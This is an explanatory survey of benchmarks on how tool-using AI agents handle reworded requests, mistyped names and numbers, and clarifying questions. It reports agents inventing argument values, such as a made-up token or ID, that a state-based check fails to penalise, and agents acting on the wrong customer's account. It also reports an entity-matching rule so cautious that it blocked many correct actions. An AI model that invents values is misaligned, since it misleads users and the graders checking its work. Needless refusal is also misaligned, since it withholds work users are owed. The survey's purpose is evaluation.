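Indirect requests lowered scores most consistently. On ToolTalk, the 95% interval for the drop is wide, from 10.9 to 35.4 points, but far from zero. Two other models also scored lower there when the request was indirect, GPT-5.4-mini by 19.7 points and Kimi K2.6 by 14.3. Formal requests lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score by 16.7 points, but Kimi K2.6's by only 3.5, a drop that could be due to chance.

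The smaller effects on ToolTalk are hard to interpret. The concise style was meant as a harmless control, but it lowered the success rate by 9.0 points. Ungrammatical requests, some with misspellings like "recieve", lowered it by 9.3 points, barely more than shortening a request did.

Only 64 of the 90 indirect variants on WorkBench passed the checks, mainly because requests that hid the action often no longer identified which record to change. Yet the detailed results list 90 tasks for this style. If they include the rejected variants, some of the 10.7-point loss comes from missing information. The formal variants passed the checks at a much higher rate, so their 12.2-point loss is more reliable evidence.

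Chen and colleagues also tested synthetic versions of four varieties of English, with as many dialect features as their rules allowed. Scores fell by 2.6 to 3.9 points on EnronQA and by 0 to 14.7 points on the agent tests.

### What the agents left out

On ToolTalk, the share of required calls that the agent made fell by 11.3 points when requests were reworded to be indirect and by 10.3 points when they were reworded to be formal. The rate of incorrect actions rose by 3.0 points for indirect requests and fell by 1.9 points for formal ones, but both changes are small enough to be due to chance.

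Formal wording made the agent succeed less often on WorkBench. Chen and colleagues ran each of the 90 tasks three times, for 270 runs per style. The agent made no tool call in 1 run with the original wording and in 33 runs with formal wording. Successful runs fell from 245 to 212, and the additional runs without a tool call could account for nearly all of that loss. Runs with an unwanted side effect also fell, from 24 to 13, as one would expect when the agent acts less often.

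The agent rarely failed to act on indirect requests. It made no tool calls in only 4 of the 270 runs, so most of the additional failures came from runs in which it took the wrong action or completed only part of the task.

Chen and colleagues suggest that these styles do harm because they make the request less explicit. They checked whether the verb that names the action, such as "move", was still the main verb in each variant. On WorkBench, it was the main verb in only 4.7% of indirect requests and 15.5% of formal ones. Formal requests usually kept the verb but moved it into a subordinate clause, as in "I wanted to check whether you could move...".

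Grammar can't be the full explanation, however. The verb stayed in the same position in only 14.4% of verbose WorkBench requests, slightly less often than in formal ones, but the success rate fell by just 1.9 points.

The formal phrasing itself may have contributed. The instructions for writing formal variants suggested openings such as "Could you please confirm..." and "I wanted to check...", which suit a question about an email but could make an instruction to delete one sound like a request for information. An agent that replies only with text in that case has misread an ambiguous message, which is more forgivable than ignoring a clear order. The count of runs without a tool call also doesn't distinguish an agent that asked for confirmation from one that did nothing and claimed success.

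### When rewording changes a value

New wording can change an argument without making it wrong, as "Miami, FL" shows. Something similar seems to have happened on WorkBench. Casual wording reduced the agreement between the agent's calls and the listed calls by 14.8 points on a scale of 0 to 100, the largest fall for any style, but the success rate fell by only 0.4 points. The agent evidently reached the right result through calls that differed from the listed ones, so comparing only the calls would have made this look like a serious failure.

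On EnronQA, the assistant used the user's whole message as its search query, so asides about a busy day became part of the search. Verbose questions lowered accuracy by 26.0 points with BM25, a traditional keyword search, and by 3.0 points with SPLADE, a search method trained to weight words by importance.

Chen and colleagues found that BM25 missed the right email much more often when the rewording added a lot of padding. Among questions for which BM25 had found the right email before the rewording, it still found it for 95.7% of the least padded quarter of the verbose versions, but for only 44.6% of the most padded quarter. An agent that writes its own short search query might avoid most of this loss.

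Users would often have no way of noticing that the search had missed the right email. This happened 237 times across the main EnronQA runs with SPLADE, and in 176 of those cases the model still gave a confident answer.

### When rewording leads to the wrong tool

There is little evidence on this. The clearest case is the "summarise the document" bug report that Zhou and colleagues cite, where the agent confused two document tools, `vector_doc` and `list_doc`. Rewording is most likely to change which tool the agent chooses when the words could plausibly fit two tools.

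Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor also kept the original requests and added an average of three related tools to each. Accuracy fell by 1 to 8% in relative terms, and 23 to 56% of the resulting failures, depending on the model, involved the wrong tool. They did not combine the extra tools with reworded requests, and the rewording test in AgentRobustBench also left the list of tools unchanged. Neither study therefore covers the common situation where a user phrases a request unexpectedly and the agent has several similar tools to choose from.

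### The prompt-robustness ratio

A 10-point drop in accuracy is proportionally larger for an agent that starts at 50% than for one that starts at 90%. Rabanser and colleagues account for this with their prompt-robustness ratio, described earlier, which divides accuracy on reworded requests by accuracy on the originals and caps the result.

Suppose an agent attempts 26 tasks, five times each with the original wording and five times each with new wording. It succeeds in 78 of the 130 original runs (60%) and 65 of the 130 reworded runs (50%), so its ratio is 0.50 ÷ 0.60, or 0.83. If it had succeeded in 84 of the reworded runs, the ratio would have been 1.08, which the cap reduces to 1.

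The same calculation puts the results above on a common scale.

| Test | Original | Reworded | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentRobustBench, values unchanged | 66.3% | 64.2% | 0.97 |
| WorkBench, indirect | 90.7% | 80.0% | 0.88 |
| WorkBench, formal | 90.7% | 78.5% | 0.87 |
| BFCL, names could change form | 94.1% | 80.1% | 0.85 |
| ToolTalk, formal | 50.7% | 36.8% | 0.73 |
| ToolTalk, indirect | 52.4% | 29.9% | 0.57 |

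The cap at 1 makes agents look slightly more fragile than they are, because it removes chance gains but not chance losses. If an agent had a 60% chance of success in every run, whatever the wording, its capped ratio would average about 0.96 over 130 runs of each kind, so a score slightly below 1 is not evidence of a problem.

Rabanser and colleagues measured the ratio for 15 models on the 26 τ-bench airline tasks and on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. They used GPT-4o to reword each task in five ways. On τ-bench, rewording reduced the performance of most leading models only slightly. On GAIA, several models' performance fell much more, though the newest models generally did somewhat better than their predecessors. The models differed more in how they handled rewording than in how they handled simulated tool faults or changed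 data formats, which most of them handled well.

The researchers suggest that rewording does less harm on τ-bench because its tools allow only a few sensible courses of action. On GAIA, a slightly different reading of the question can lead an agent to run a different web search, and each later step builds on that mistake.

These ratios do not measure the effect of rewording alone, because the new versions imitate hurried typing, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. Some also change the task. One original question was about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. It was reworded in one version as "whats the population of paris", so the agent no longer had to identify the city.

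## What happens when the name or number itself is wrong?

A wrong name or number is harder to repair than a misspelled word, because names and numbers lack the redundancy of ordinary English. The agent has to find the intended value elsewhere or ask the user for it. Very few tests put such mistakes into typed requests, so most of the evidence comes from related problems, such as two customers with the same name.

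### Which wrong values can an agent repair?

How an agent can repair a value depends on where else the right one exists.

| Source of the right value | Mistake | Repair | When the repair fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | A hotel in "Mancester" | Manchester | "Edinburg" could mean Edinburgh, but it is also a city in Texas |
| A fixed list in the tool schema | A "duoble" room, where the tool accepts "single", "double" or "family" | "double" | The slip produces another item on the list, such as shirt size XS instead of XL |
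| A database | Booking HX4812, which doesn't exist, from a guest whose only booking is HX4821 | Look up the guest's bookings and suggest HX4821 | HX4812 exists too |
| Only the user | A transfer of £510 instead of £150 | Read the amount back before sending it | The user says yes without looking |

General knowledge can sometimes make up for a missing code. When Xiong and colleagues removed "ja" from "Japanese language (ja)", the request still made sense and the agent did not fail. In another of their examples, however, a tool required a region abbreviation and the user had asked about Australia. The agent passed "US", which has the right form but is the wrong country.

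### How often does a wrong digit match another order?

Suppose a shop has 2 million live orders, each with a randomly assigned 8-digit number. There are 100 million possible numbers, so one in 50 belongs to a live order. If a customer gets a digit wrong, the number will match someone else's order about 2% of the time. In the other 98% of cases, the search finds nothing, so the agent can detect the error.

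The risk is much higher if the shop numbers its orders consecutively, say from 41000000 to 42999999. There are 72 ways to get one digit of an order number wrong, because each of the eight digits can change to nine others. Changing any of the last six digits gives another live order, which accounts for 54 of the 72. Changing the second digit from 1 to 2, or from 2 to 1, adds one more. So 55 of the 72 possible errors, or 76%, lead to another order.

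The shop can prevent this with a check digit, a final digit that software calculates from the others. Payment cards use the Luhn formula for this. To check the number 48210934, the software doubles every other digit, starting with the second from the right, and subtracts 9 from any result above 9. The 3, 0, 2 and 4 become 6, 0, 4 and 8. Adding these to the four unchanged digits (4, 9, 1 and 8) gives 40, and the number passes because 40 is a multiple of 10. Changing any one digit changes the total by 1 to 9, so the number fails.

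The Luhn check also catches most swaps of neighbouring digits, but not a swap of 0 and 9. If the customer types 48219034 instead of 48210934, the total is still 40, so the number passes. The check also can't catch a valid number copied from the wrong email.

A failed check does not reveal the right number. For each of the eight positions, exactly one replacement digit would make the number pass, so there are eight possible one-digit corrections. The agent still has to check the shop's records or ask the customer.

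Searching the records for similar numbers works well only if the search is narrow. With random numbering and no check digit, the 72 numbers that differ by one digit from the mistyped one include the intended order and, on average, 1.4 other live orders, so the agent would have to choose between strangers' orders. If it searches only the customer's orders, and there are ten of them, the chance that a second one also differs by one digit is below one in 100,000. Consecutive numbering makes this search less reliable too, because two orders that a customer places minutes apart may differ only in the last digit.

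### When does the error stay silent?

A wrong order number causes a silent error only if it matches an existing record, but a wrong date or amount can cause one without matching anything. For example, a transfer of £510 goes through if the account has enough money, because no record shows that the user meant £150.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, measured what agents do when a lookup returns the wrong person. They used retail tasks from τ-bench, where the agent can find a customer by name and zip code. The lookup tool returns only the first match, with no indication that others exist. They added a second customer with the same name and zip code to 87 tasks, then ran each task with 13 models.

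When the tool returned the added customer, the agents changed that customer's records or used their payment method in 23.2% of the 1,131 conversations. In 18.7%, they did so without questioning the account. They completed 10.2% of the tasks, compared with 64.7% when there was just one customer. Two of the newest models, which ran 40 of the tasks, still changed the wrong account in about one conversation in five.

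The users in this test made no mistake, but a typo can have the same effect. If a customer types "Jon Smith" instead of "John Smith" and a Jon Smith lives in the same zip code, the agent's search returns one plausible record and no warning.

A warning from the tool makes a large difference to whether agents go ahead with a request. In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues asked agents to do things such as cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation, and varied what the search returned. The table shows how often the agents went ahead. The newest models were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

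| What the search returned | 36 earlier models | Three newest models |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching reservation | 80% | 96–100% |
| One of two matches, with no hint of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| One of two matches, with a note that the total was two | 54% | 0% |
| Both matches | 20% | 0% |

Whenever the tool reported how many reservations matched, the newest models looked up the second one and never cancelled either. Without the count, they behaved as if there were only one. Better models therefore can't fully make up for a tool that hides the other matches.

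In the retail test, the best remedy was a tool that returned no account until the customer gave a matching street address. Agents then completed 66.5% of the tasks, about the same as with one customer (66.0%), and could not reach the wrong account. This works only for customers who know the address on file and type it correctly. A misspelled street might well fail the check, but the agent would know that it had failed.

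An agent that is told about an error may still fail to correct it. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines why agents built on small models repeat a call that has just failed. In one of its constructed failures, the agent should look up Dana Bergmann, but the call contains the name Alex Ramirez. The tool returns a message that the contact can't be found, and sending the same name again can't help.

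### Should an agent correct a misspelled name?

If someone types "Book an appointment for Jonh Smith" to a clinic's agent, the agent can copy the name, correct it, search for similar names or ask about the spelling. The best choice depends mainly on whether the clinic already has a record for the patient.

Copying identifiers exactly as the user wrote them is the safest default. *RGFC* (2026) describes a program that enforces this by comparing a draft tool call with the user's request. If a number or text value differs, the program tells the model to use the exact number or wording from the request. This should stop an agent from inventing a booking number or changing a correct one. But if the user typed "Jonh" and the model corrected it to "John", the program would tell the model to restore the misspelling.

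Correcting a spelling is riskier than it looks, because many unusual spellings are right. "Jonh" is probably a slip, but "Jhon" is a common first name in Colombia. Someone called Smyth may have trouble boarding a plane if an agent books the ticket for Smith. Companies also choose odd spellings, such as Lyft, and a user may mean a misspelling literally, as in "Find every page where I wrote 'recieve'".

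Language models are also unreliable at recognising unusual names as names. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) reports that models tended to label a name as a place or an organisation if it resembled one. When a name resembled a mineral, a bacterium or a medical syndrome, they very often failed to detect it at all. A model that doesn't recognise a surname will struggle to judge whether it is spelled correctly.

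Searching for similar names makes sense when the person should already be on file. In *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026), an agent wrote itself a rule to do this after it tried to send an email to a name instead of an address. It would search for the exact name, then for similar ones. If several contacts matched, it would pick the best by exact name, city or most recent contact, and ask the user if the choice was still unclear. The most recent contact is a weak tie-breaker, since the user may now mean a different person with the same name.

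*Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (Suresh Babu and Indukuri, 2026) proposes a stricter rule. The agent scores each candidate from 0 to 1 for how well it fits the request. It acts only if the top score exceeds a set threshold and beats the runner-up by a set margin. If John Smith scores 0.90 and Jon Smith 0.88, the agent asks, even though 0.90 is high.

They tested the idea on 60 office tasks with five models, using prompts instead of numerical scores. Agents that had to act chose the right tool every time but the wrong person, document or event in 24 to 26% of runs. Agents that followed the rule never acted on the wrong one, but they completed only 31.7% of the tasks, compared with 74.0% for agents that had to act. Some tasks had no single right answer, so agents that had to act could only fail them. The rule was also too cautious, because it prevented many actions that agents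 without it got right.

A second detail, such as a date of birth, can settle more cases than comparing spellings more closely. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026) tests how well models can tell whether two records refer to the same person or organisation. One 14-billion-parameter model did best when prompted to allow for variations in names and look for contradictions in dates, identification numbers and other details. It scored 98.2% on F1, which penalises both missed and false matches. An agent given only a typed name has nothing else to compare, so it may first have to ask for the date of birth.

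When an agent is asked to create a new clinic record for a name that looks misspelled, the only safe way to proceed is to confirm the spelling with the user, because the clinic has no existing record to compare it with. Answering the question takes the user some time, but so does dealing with a medical record under the wrong name.

Even so, confirmation doesn't always work. *τ-Elicitation* (Ray and Barres, 2026) studied voice agents that collect a single value, such as a name, email address or code, from a cooperative simulated caller. The agents chose when to check what they had heard. Among 347 values that they first got wrong, 35% ended up correct when the agent both read the value back and asked for the spelling, compared with 10% when it did neither. Agents often repeated the error or made up a new value. A typed reply can't be misheard, but the agent still has to use the corrected value.

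### How to score each choice

A fair test would score the same misspelling differently depending on the task.

| Request | Correct action | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Find the patient "Jonh Smith", born 3 May 1980; one John Smith on file has that birth date | Use that record | Accept any search that ends at the right record |
| Find "Jonh Smith"; the file has a John Smith and a Jon Smith | Ask which one | Mark a guess wrong, even if it happens to be right |
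| Register a new patient, "Jonh Smith" | Ask about the spelling | Accept the question, then require the spelling that the user confirms |
| Register "Jhon Smyth", with a note that the spelling is right | Copy it | Mark any change wrong |
| Find pages that contain "recieve" | Copy it | Mark "receive" wrong |

A test needs to include correct but unusual names as well as misspelled ones. If every odd spelling in the test is a mistake, an agent that always corrects odd spellings will get full marks, then change the correctly spelled names of real customers when it is put to use.

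Free text should be scored less strictly than names. *Extending FunctionGemma for Practical On-Device Mobile Function Calling* (2026) includes a manual review of errors made by a small model that runs on phones. The model sometimes rephrased or normalised the text of a message or map search, and the reviewers attributed some of these errors to ambiguous labels.

Salesforce's *BFCL Audio* announcement describes a way to let agents ask questions without rewarding unnecessary ones. For each spoken request, the testers list the values the agent may ask about, such as a person's name or a filename. If a language model decides that the agent's question is about the spelling or exact form of a listed value, a simulated user answers it. The question earns no points, but the agent can use the answer to make the right tool call. The same method would work for typed requests.

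### What tests of argument values have found

In the τ-Elicitation tasks, an agent that communicated by text got all 200 values exactly right, including long codes and email addresses full of symbols. This suggests that miscopying typed values is a minor problem for current models in short exchanges. The users typed everything correctly, so the result doesn't show what happens when users make mistakes.

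Older models made more mistakes of their own. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *HammerBench*, tested ten models as phone assistants, with 1,063 tools based on the functions of popular apps. In some of the conversations, the agent asked for one missing value at a time. By the last turn, when the user had supplied everything, the models had these error rates:

| Error in the tool call | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
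|---|---|---|
| An argument that should not be there | 6.6% (GPT-4o) | 25.5% (ToolACE-8B) |
| A missing argument | 2.1% (Llama 3.1 70B) | 22.1% (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| A wrong value | 4.1% (Qwen2.5-72B) | 8.4% (GPT-4o) |

Nine of the ten models added an unwanted argument more often than they got a value wrong. In one case, a user asked about airline points and gave the passenger's name, Bob, but not his ID number. The model filled in "123456789". That number looks plausible, so a tool might accept it and return a stranger's points.

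HammerBench also includes users who change a value partway through a conversation. In one example, a user says their train is G123, then apologises and changes it to D789. The model put D789 in the train number field, but the call was still wrong because it also put G123 in a second field, as if the user wanted to switch trains.

Wang and colleagues measured the effect of such changes by the share of turns that a model handled correctly before its first mistake. When the user changed a value before the tool ran, this share fell by an average of 2.5 percentage points across the ten models, though GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better than without the change. When the change came after the tool had run, all ten models did worse, by 5.8 to 12.0 points. Some dropped values that the user hadn't changed. When one user asked for directions from People's Square to an airport and then changed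 the destination to Bondi Beach, the model left out the starting point. A guest who corrects a wrong date in the agent's reply is in much the same situation, though current models may handle it better.

Xiong and colleagues added complicated descriptions and look-alike values to typed requests without making the requests wrong. The researchers counted how often four models passed a value that didn't match the task. The models did this fairly often even after a harmless change, such as a different naming style in the tool's output, so the rate after such changes can serve as a rough baseline.

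| Model | Harmless change | Similar values added | Value described in a complicated way |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18.8% | 20.7% | 27.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.3% | 19.5% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Plus | 9.0% | 11.7% | 17.0% |
| ToolLLaMA-v2 | 0.8% | 4.2% | 17.0% |

Complicated descriptions raised the rate by 8 to 16 points over that baseline, while similar values raised it by at most 3.3. These models could usually ignore a stray value but had more trouble working out what a complicated description referred to.

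The clearest measurements of corrupted values come from speech. *BFCL Audio*, a set of about 6,200 spoken tasks, found that noise lowered even the best system's score by about 10%, and that the worst mistakes were ones that went unnoticed, such as misheard names and numbers. *From Text to Voice* (2026) compared spoken and typed versions of the same requests. Wrong argument values were the largest group of failures that speech introduced, at 57.2% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and 54.3% for GPT-Realtime-1.5.

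A misheard value can also cause an obvious failure. *τ-Voice* (2026) reports that authentication was the most common obstacle in its failed calls. Agents got names and email addresses wrong even when callers spelled them out, so they could not find the account or continue the call. This kind of failure leaves the caller without help but doesn't change anyone else's booking.

### Why so few tests contain wrong values

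Changing a name or number in a request can change the correct answer. The original answer key still applies if a tester misspells "the" as "teh", but if the tester changes order 48210934 to 48210937, the right response might be a search, a question or a refusal, depending on what the shop's records contain. Someone has to work out the right response for every altered request, and exact-match scoring can't represent most of these responses.

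Test builders therefore protect values such as names and numbers from typos, as AgentRobustBench does in its instructions to the typo generator. *CoVe* (2026), a method for training customer service agents, goes further and makes its simulated customers more careful than real ones. They are told not to make up an order number. If the agent asks for one they don't have, they say they don't remember it and describe the product instead.

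NoisyToolBench, an older test of unclear requests, does have a category for instructions with errors. A few newer projects also alter values, but each chooses errors whose correct answer is easy to establish:

- In one task from *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a user wants to return a recent Amazon order and has several. When the agent asks which to return, the user says the last 32. The account doesn't have that many, and the right number is 4. A careful agent can detect the mistake by looking at the account, but it has to go back to the user for the number.
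- *SpokenUS* (2026) simulates callers who give long values, such as phone numbers, in several parts. It alters a part 20% of the time and has the caller correct it in the next turn ("Wait, I meant..."). The right value is never in doubt for long.
- *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) replaces one value in the agent's first call with a wrong but valid one, such as Manchester for London, another patient's number or a date 180 days off. The user's request stays correct, so the agent can compare it with the result and notice the mismatch.

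That last comparison is impossible when the user makes the mistake. If a user types Manchester but means London, the forecast for Manchester matches the request.

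## Do agents ask the user or guess?

Whether agents ask or guess depends on the model and on what is missing. When a user leaves out a value that a tool requires, some recent models nearly always ask for it, while others usually call the tool anyway. Even the newest agents seldom ask about a preference that the user hasn't mentioned. On NoisyToolBench, the best-known early test, most models asked far more often when instructed to.

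### What people get wrong in their requests

Wang, Shi and colleagues introduced NoisyToolBench in *Learning to Ask*, which they first posted in September 2024 and later extended to newer models. Ten volunteers each wrote one request for each of 100 tools, for a total of 1,000. The researchers then picked out the faulty requests by hand and sorted them.

| Fault | Share of faulty requests | Example |
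|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 56.0% | "Set an alarm to wake me up", with no time |
| Several possible referents | 11.3% | A question about the director of *The Matrix*, when more than one version exists |
| Errors | 17.3% | A Twitter login with a mistyped password |
| Beyond the tools | 15.3% | A request that none of the available tools can carry out |

These percentages are consistent with 150 faulty requests, split 84, 17, 26 and 23. That would be 15% of the total, but some larger numbers of faulty requests would fit too.

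Unlike typical users, the volunteers could see the tools when they wrote. A hotel guest wouldn't know which arguments `change_booking` needs, so real users probably leave out more and ask for more things that the tools can't do. The volunteers also had no actual bookings or orders, so they had few chances to miscopy a number. The 17.3% is therefore weak evidence of how common value errors are.

### How the test works

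To build the test, the researchers took 200 fault-free requests from ToolBench, an older collection of tool-use tasks, and rewrote each one to contain a fault. The accuracy scores are all multiples of 2%, so there were probably 50 requests for each kind of fault. For every request, they also wrote the question an agent should ask, the user's answer and the tool calls that should follow.

A program simulates the user and compares the agent's question with the expected one using similarity matching. If they are close enough, it gives the prepared answer. Otherwise it replies, "Sorry, I cannot provide additional information about this."

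Matching an agent's question to the expected one can go wrong in both directions. If the expected question is "What date would you like to move the booking to?", an agent that asks "Which day suits you?" might get no answer. One that asks "What date did you make the booking?" might receive the new date, because the two questions share so many words. The automatic evaluation was right 90% of the time when checked against human annotators' scores for 50 cases.

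The test has three measures of accuracy:

- **Right question:** the agent asks the expected question at any point in the conversation.
- **Right calls:** the agent makes all the expected calls with the correct arguments.
- **Right answer:** the agent's final reply does what the user wanted, using the results of those calls.

GPT-4o judges the second and third measures. When the tools can't handle a request, only the first measure applies, and the agent passes by telling the user that it can't help. The researchers also count irrelevant or repeated questions.

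### What happened when the prompt told agents to ask

The researchers compared ordinary step-by-step prompting, in which the model reasons before it acts, with a version they call "ask-when-needed", in which the model also checks before each tool call whether the user's information is complete and correct. If something is missing or looks wrong, the model asks the user about it and makes no call until it has what it needs. The prompt includes worked examples of the different faults.

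The table shows the results for requests with errors. Each arrow goes from the result with ordinary prompting to the result with ask-when-needed prompting, and the last column covers only ask-when-needed prompting.

| Model | Right question | Right calls | Right answer | Redundant questions per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50% → 74% | 24% → 48% | 16% → 28% | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 52% → 48% | 26% → 34% | 24% → 34% | 0.36 |
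| GPT-4o | 12% → 60% | 12% → 44% | 10% → 32% | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10% → 40% | 14% → 30% | 14% → 26% | 0.04 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 8% → 58% | 12% → 28% | 6% → 22% | 0.48 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8% → 34% | 26% → 34% | 24% → 26% | 0.36 |
| o3-mini | 0% → 58% | 4% → 42% | 4% → 32% | 0.44 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% → 50% | 8% → 34% | 6% → 22% | 0.12 |

On average, the new prompt raised the share of right questions by 35 percentage points and the share of right calls by 21. All these models are now old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

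With ordinary prompting, o3-mini asked none of the expected questions about any kind of fault. A model that weighed each request and sometimes misjudged it would have asked at least once or twice, so o3-mini probably didn't treat asking as an option in that set-up. That would explain why changing the prompt made such a difference.

An agent that asks the right question can still make the wrong tool call, because it has to use the answer and complete the rest of the task. The gap between right questions and right calls was widest when the instructions were missing information. In those cases, the new prompt raised GPT-4o's right questions from 52% to 90%, but its right calls only from 48% to 58% and its right answers from 34% to 36%.

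Agents also made some right tool calls without asking the right question. Claude 3.5 Haiku did this for at least 18% of requests with errors, since it made the right calls for 26% but asked the right question for only 8%. Either it could work out the correct value from the rest of the request, or the judge was too lenient.

The number of redundant questions looks modest, but the researchers give no figures for ordinary prompting to compare it with. Gemini 1.5 Flash asked many more in one case, averaging 9.08 redundant questions on requests with several possible referents when the researchers combined the new prompt with a method that tries many sequences of actions.

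### A mistyped password looks like any other

The Twitter example shows a weakness in the category of errors. Like a mistyped booking number, a mistyped password looks valid, so the agent has no reason to ask about it until the login fails. Asking every user to confirm their password first would annoy those who had typed it correctly, so it is more sensible to try the login and ask the user only if it fails.

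The scoring allows for this by counting the right question at any point. The ask-when-needed prompt, however, tells the agent to settle doubts before it calls a tool. That is good advice for an error the agent can see, such as a booking for 31 June, or an action it can't undo, such as a bank transfer, but it achieves little for a password.

NoisyToolBench gives one score for all 50 requests with errors, so it doesn't separate errors an agent could see in the request from those that only a tool call could reveal. A low score might mean that the agent overlooked obvious mistakes, or that it made a reasonable attempt and handled the failure badly.

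### Would an agent that always asks do well?

An agent that questioned every user about every detail would do well on the first measure, because every request in the main test is faulty. Only the count of redundant questions would show that it asks whether or not it needs to.

Wang, Shi and colleagues therefore ran a separate check on 200 clear requests from ToolBench. The table shows the share of right answers.

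| Model | Ordinary prompt | Ask-when-needed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 64% | 64% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 60% | 64% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 36% | 40% |

The new prompt did no clear harm. GPT-4o answered even error-free requests correctly only 54% of the time. Errors in the requests reduced that to 10%, and the new prompt raised it to 32%, recovering half of the loss.

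A second check used 200 clear requests from ShortcutsBench, a test based on real apps. The share of correct calls rose by 4 points for Claude, fell by 2.5 points for GPT-4o and stayed the same for the other two models. Changes this small could easily be due to chance.

Neither check reports how many questions the agents asked. An agent could question the user about every clear request and still get full marks for its answer, so the results show that the prompt kept accuracy roughly level, but not that it spared users needless questions. In a user study, five of the original volunteers rated the agent's questions 4.2 out of 5 for relevance and helpfulness, but they were judging questions about requests they had written themselves, and five people are too few for a firm conclusion.

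### Tests that treat asking as an action

Two benchmarks from Tencent include asking the user as one of the actions an agent must choose from. *Multi-Mission Tool Bench* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) consists of conversations with one to four related tasks. For each task, the right response is to call one tool, call several tools, chat without a tool, or ask for missing details and then make the call. *C³-Bench* (2025), from the same team, has the same structure and number of tests, and some models' scores are nearly identical on both, so the two benchmarks are not independent evidence.

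To create the reference answers, the researchers gave a language model rules about when to ask the user. It had to ask if a required value was missing or if it couldn't work the value out, as with a product's ID number, and also if a value was incomplete, as with the IP address "192.22". An IPv4 address normally has four numbers, so the mistake is visible in the request. Guessing would be risky because some network software reads "192.22" as shorthand for 192.0.0.22, a valid address that the user probably didn't mean.

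The rules also list values the model should fill in without asking: country codes, the approximate coordinates of a named place, and dates it can work out from today's date.

The next table compares tasks that required a question with tasks that needed only one tool call. Each percentage for the first group is based on 256 tasks.

| Benchmark | Model | Ask, then call | Call one tool |
|---|---|---|---|
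| Multi-Mission Tool Bench | o1 | 45.7% | 63.3% |
| | GPT-4o | 35.9% | 54.7% |
| | Qwen2.5-72B | 27.3% | 56.3% |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 29.3% |
| C³-Bench | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 52.3% | 56.6% |
| | o1 | 48.0% | 54.3% |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.4% | 57.8% |
| | GPT-4.1 | 34.4% | 57.4% |

No model scored above 52.3% on the tasks that required a question. An agent also failed if it asked and then made the wrong call, so a failure doesn't always mean that the agent guessed.

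Agents also made the mistake of asking when they didn't need to. In one conversation, a pilot asked about the weather at San Francisco International Airport, then typed "Weather alerts, delay information?" GPT-4.1 looked up both for the same airport. The model with the best score for asking, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, asked which airport the pilot meant.

*C³-Bench* also contains a value error that its makers seem to have missed. In a sample conversation, a user who wants to mark a point on a map types "122.4194, San Francisco". The agent asks for the longitude, and the user replies "37.7749". The agent then passes 122.4194 as the latitude without questioning it, although no latitude is higher than 90. The user had given the two numbers in the wrong order and left out the longitude's minus sign. Correcting only the order would put San Francisco in the Yellow Sea, off the coast of China.

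Yu, Yang and colleagues also sorted the agents' errors by type. Invented values were 8.1% of GPT-4o's errors and 5.1% of o1's, and wrong values were 15.5% and 11.4%. Most of the rest were errors in choosing tools. These are shares of all errors, so they don't show how often an agent invented a value when it should have asked.

### When filling a gap is not a guess

An agent that asked about every missing value would be tiresome, so a fair test has to accept some values that the user never typed. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, gives its judge explicit rules for missing values. The agent passes if it asks, uses a reasonable default, infers the value correctly from the context or explains what is missing. It fails if it invents a value or silently assumes something critical.

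A default can be hard to distinguish from an assumption. *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments* (Crouse, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2026) describes training conversations that include clarifying questions. In one, a user asks for the monthly payment on a $35,000 car at 5.2% annual interest. The assistant asks for the down payment and the loan length, and the user says $8,000 and 60 months.

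The agent couldn't have known the length of the loan. Defaulting to a down payment of zero, which might seem reasonable, would give a monthly payment of about $664 over 60 months, while the correct figure is about $512. If the agent had given only the higher figure, the user might have decided that the car was too expensive. Stating the assumption would have let the user correct it.

### How often newer models ask

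Models from 2025 and 2026 vary widely in how often they ask. *Calibration is the Bottleneck* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 BFCL conversations in which one user message leaves out a value that a tool requires. The agent should ask for the value, but the user supplies it in the next message whether or not the agent asks. The table shows how many conversations contained a question from the agent and how many passed BFCL's check.

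| Model | Asked at some point | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.5% | 41.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 91.0% | 45.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 85.5% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.0% | 39.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.0% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.0% | 41.5% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 24.0% | 38.5% |
| xLAM-2-70B | 8.5% | 74.5% |
| Hammer-2.1-7B | 0.5% | 22.0% |

xLAM-2-70B, the model that passed most often, hardly ever asked the user anything. At least 66% of its conversations passed without a question. In one example, a tool needs an access token that the user hasn't given, and the model passes the made-up value "my_token". The user then supplies the real token, the model repeats the call, and the final state is correct. BFCL's check compares states and skips the turn on which the agent should have asked, so it doesn't penalise the invented value.

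An invented token does little harm if the tool rejects it, but an invented date could move a hotel booking before the guest types the real one. To test the effect of such premature calls, the researchers blocked suspect calls on the turn with the missing value and sent a fixed reply instead. GPT-5.4 then passed 52.0% of the conversations, up from 41.5%, so some of its premature calls had evidently caused problems in later steps.

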